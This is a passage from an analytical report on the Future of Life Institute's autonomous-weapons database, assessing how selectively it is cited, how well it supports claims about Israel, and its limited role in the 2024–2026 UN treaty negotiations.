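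FLI also directs readers to the database when it names five manufacturers, a purpose that a list of products suits well.

However, FLI uses its information about producers selectively. It profiles four of the ten opposing governments, and in each profile it follows the government's legal position with a remark about weapons. It mentions Anduril for the United States, Kalashnikov for Russia and Adani Defence for India, and says Israel is developing autonomous weapons "in parallel". A reader will infer that these governments are protecting their arms industries, which may be true. Yet two of the five manufacturers, Norinco and STM, are from China and Turkey, which FLI counts as supporters of a treaty. FLI quotes both governments' statements without mentioning the companies there. China's support is also heavily qualified, since it favours negotiating a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons "if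 and when conditions are ripe".

If FLI had added producers to every profile, diplomats could have seen that states with producers are on both sides of the treaty debate, and could have asked how much weight to give China's conditional support. The evidence about India is also weak. FLI cites Adani's web page on "unmanned systems", but a pilot on the ground may control everything an unmanned aircraft does.

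FLI's boldest use of the database is its statement that Israel is developing, testing, producing and using autonomous weapons, for which it cites a filtered list from the database and a *Politico* article from November 2023. The four verbs need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim about Israel | What a list of products can support |
|---|---|
| Developing | That an Israeli company is developing a weapon, though not necessarily for the Israeli state |
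| Testing | Nothing, unless an entry records a particular trial |
| Producing | That a company offers the weapon for sale, which is good but not conclusive evidence that it makes it |
| Using | Nothing about autonomous use, which only the army can confirm |

FLI therefore depends on *Politico* for the last claim. It cites the same article when it writes that Russia has "reportedly" used autonomous weapons, but it omits that word for Israel. The only additional source for the Israel claim is FLI's own database, and a list of products does not justify the extra confidence.

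Citing its own database also weakens FLI's case with the people it most needs to persuade. An Israeli diplomat who doubts the sentence and checks the reference will find one FLI publication citing another. The diplomat would find a brochure from Elbit much harder to dismiss.

### The talks from 2024 to 2026

The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Supporters of a treaty have tried to get around this by also taking the subject to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly passed a resolution with 166 votes in favour, which led to a meeting in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin on events in 2025, describes this as an expansion of the discussions from Geneva to New York.

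Every UN member could attend the meeting, and Munro and Hehir reported that a fifth of the states that came did not belong to the CCW. They welcomed the chance to discuss ethics, human rights and security as well as humanitarian law. Five weeks earlier they had announced new database entries in the newsletter issue that advertised the meeting, but they did not mention the database in their preview or later account of it.

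Support for a treaty grew over these two years, but campaigners count it in several ways. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) covers only states that accept the government experts' draft text as a basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the total halfway through the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. The lower figures do not show that support fell, because a state can favour a treaty without being ready to negotiate on a particular draft, and dozens of UN members are outside the CCW.

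| Date | Source | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Future of Life Institute | 119 | Negotiating a binding treaty (10 opposed, 59 undeclared) |
| April 2026 | Munro and Hehir | 130 | The idea of a treaty, in their national positions |
| September 2026 | Automated Decision Research | More than 70 | Negotiating on the basis of the experts' draft |
| October 2026 | Bot Mutiny | 50 | A strict mandate to negotiate |
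| November 2026 | Stop Killer Robots | 98 | A binding instrument |

In October, France was among the 50 states, led by Ireland, that proposed 25 days of negotiations in Geneva during 2027. FLI had listed France's position as undeclared in 2024. Nothing connects France's move, or the rise from 119 to 130, with the database.

FLI campaigned hard before the Review Conference. It polled about 2,000 adults in each of the United Kingdom, France and Germany and reported 87% to 94% support for a treaty. It also released a film about the negotiations. On 23 September it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross, the UN human rights office and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, who told the forum that "these technologies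 already exist and are becoming more accessible". FLI made the same argument with the database in 2024, but did not mention the database in its account of the forum.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed that it launch negotiations. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning, the proposal's text on the screen still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

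Løvold's account of who objected to what comes from one side, since he works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and the meeting was closed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she accepted that others might view it less favourably.

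FLI was among them. Its chair, Max Tegmark, called the result "an empty agreement" in FLI's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and urged frustrated states to take the issue "elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He did not name the assembly but probably meant the UN General Assembly, which FLI had described in 2024 as the most likely place for a treaty to emerge.

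Moving there would end the veto but would not oblige any state to join. If the United States, Israel and Russia stayed out, the treaty would not bind the home countries of three of the five manufacturers in FLI's guide. FLI argues that treaties also influence states that don't join them. It cites the 1997 landmine treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never ratified. FLI says they still adopted policies to limit the use and production of such mines. It also expects a treaty to slow the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups, even if a great power does not sign at first.

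Tegmark did not mention the database either, nor did Løvold or the Associated Press in their reports. It would have helped little that week, because the governments were arguing about whether to negotiate and whether the result should be binding, not about whether the weapons exist. Tegmark's claim that autonomous weapons "are killing innocent civilians" also needed evidence of attacks, which FLI takes from the press. On its home page, FLI cites a *New York Times* report from August 2026 that a drone "guided entirely by A.I." had killed three civilians.

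The database could be more useful if states begin to draft rules. If the entries were detailed enough, diplomats could use them to check which weapons a proposed ban would outlaw, restrict or miss.

### Outside use and criticism

Two web searches and one news search for "Autonomous Weapons Watch" returned only FLI's own pages. They turned up no citations of the database by journalists, scholars, parliaments, UN bodies or other campaigns, and no criticism of it.

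This is weak evidence that nobody has used the database. The searches did not cover academic indexes or Wikipedia, and only a minority of the results were opened. General search engines are also poor at finding footnotes in parliamentary reports or UN working papers. Some uses would leave no trace. For example, a reporter could find a drone in the database, then quote the manufacturer's brochure without mentioning the database.

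Even so, the database seems to have attracted less attention than Roff's did in 2016, when HuffPost interviewed her about it and other writers reported her results. Roff gave them a total and a clear finding to report. FLI has offered neither, so journalists would have to do the counting themselves, which may partly explain the difference in attention.

Other campaigners also have an alternative to the database in Automated Decision Research, the Stop Killer Robots team that tracks such weapons. The coalition's members would naturally consult it first. FLI refers readers of its own guide to the team for up-to-date information on states' positions.

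The governments that oppose a treaty have criticised the idea of new law, but they do not dispute any database entry in the statements FLI quotes. The searches also found no complaints from producers, who would have the clearest reason to object if FLI had described their weapons wrongly. This may be because the entries are accurate, or because the companies have never looked at them.
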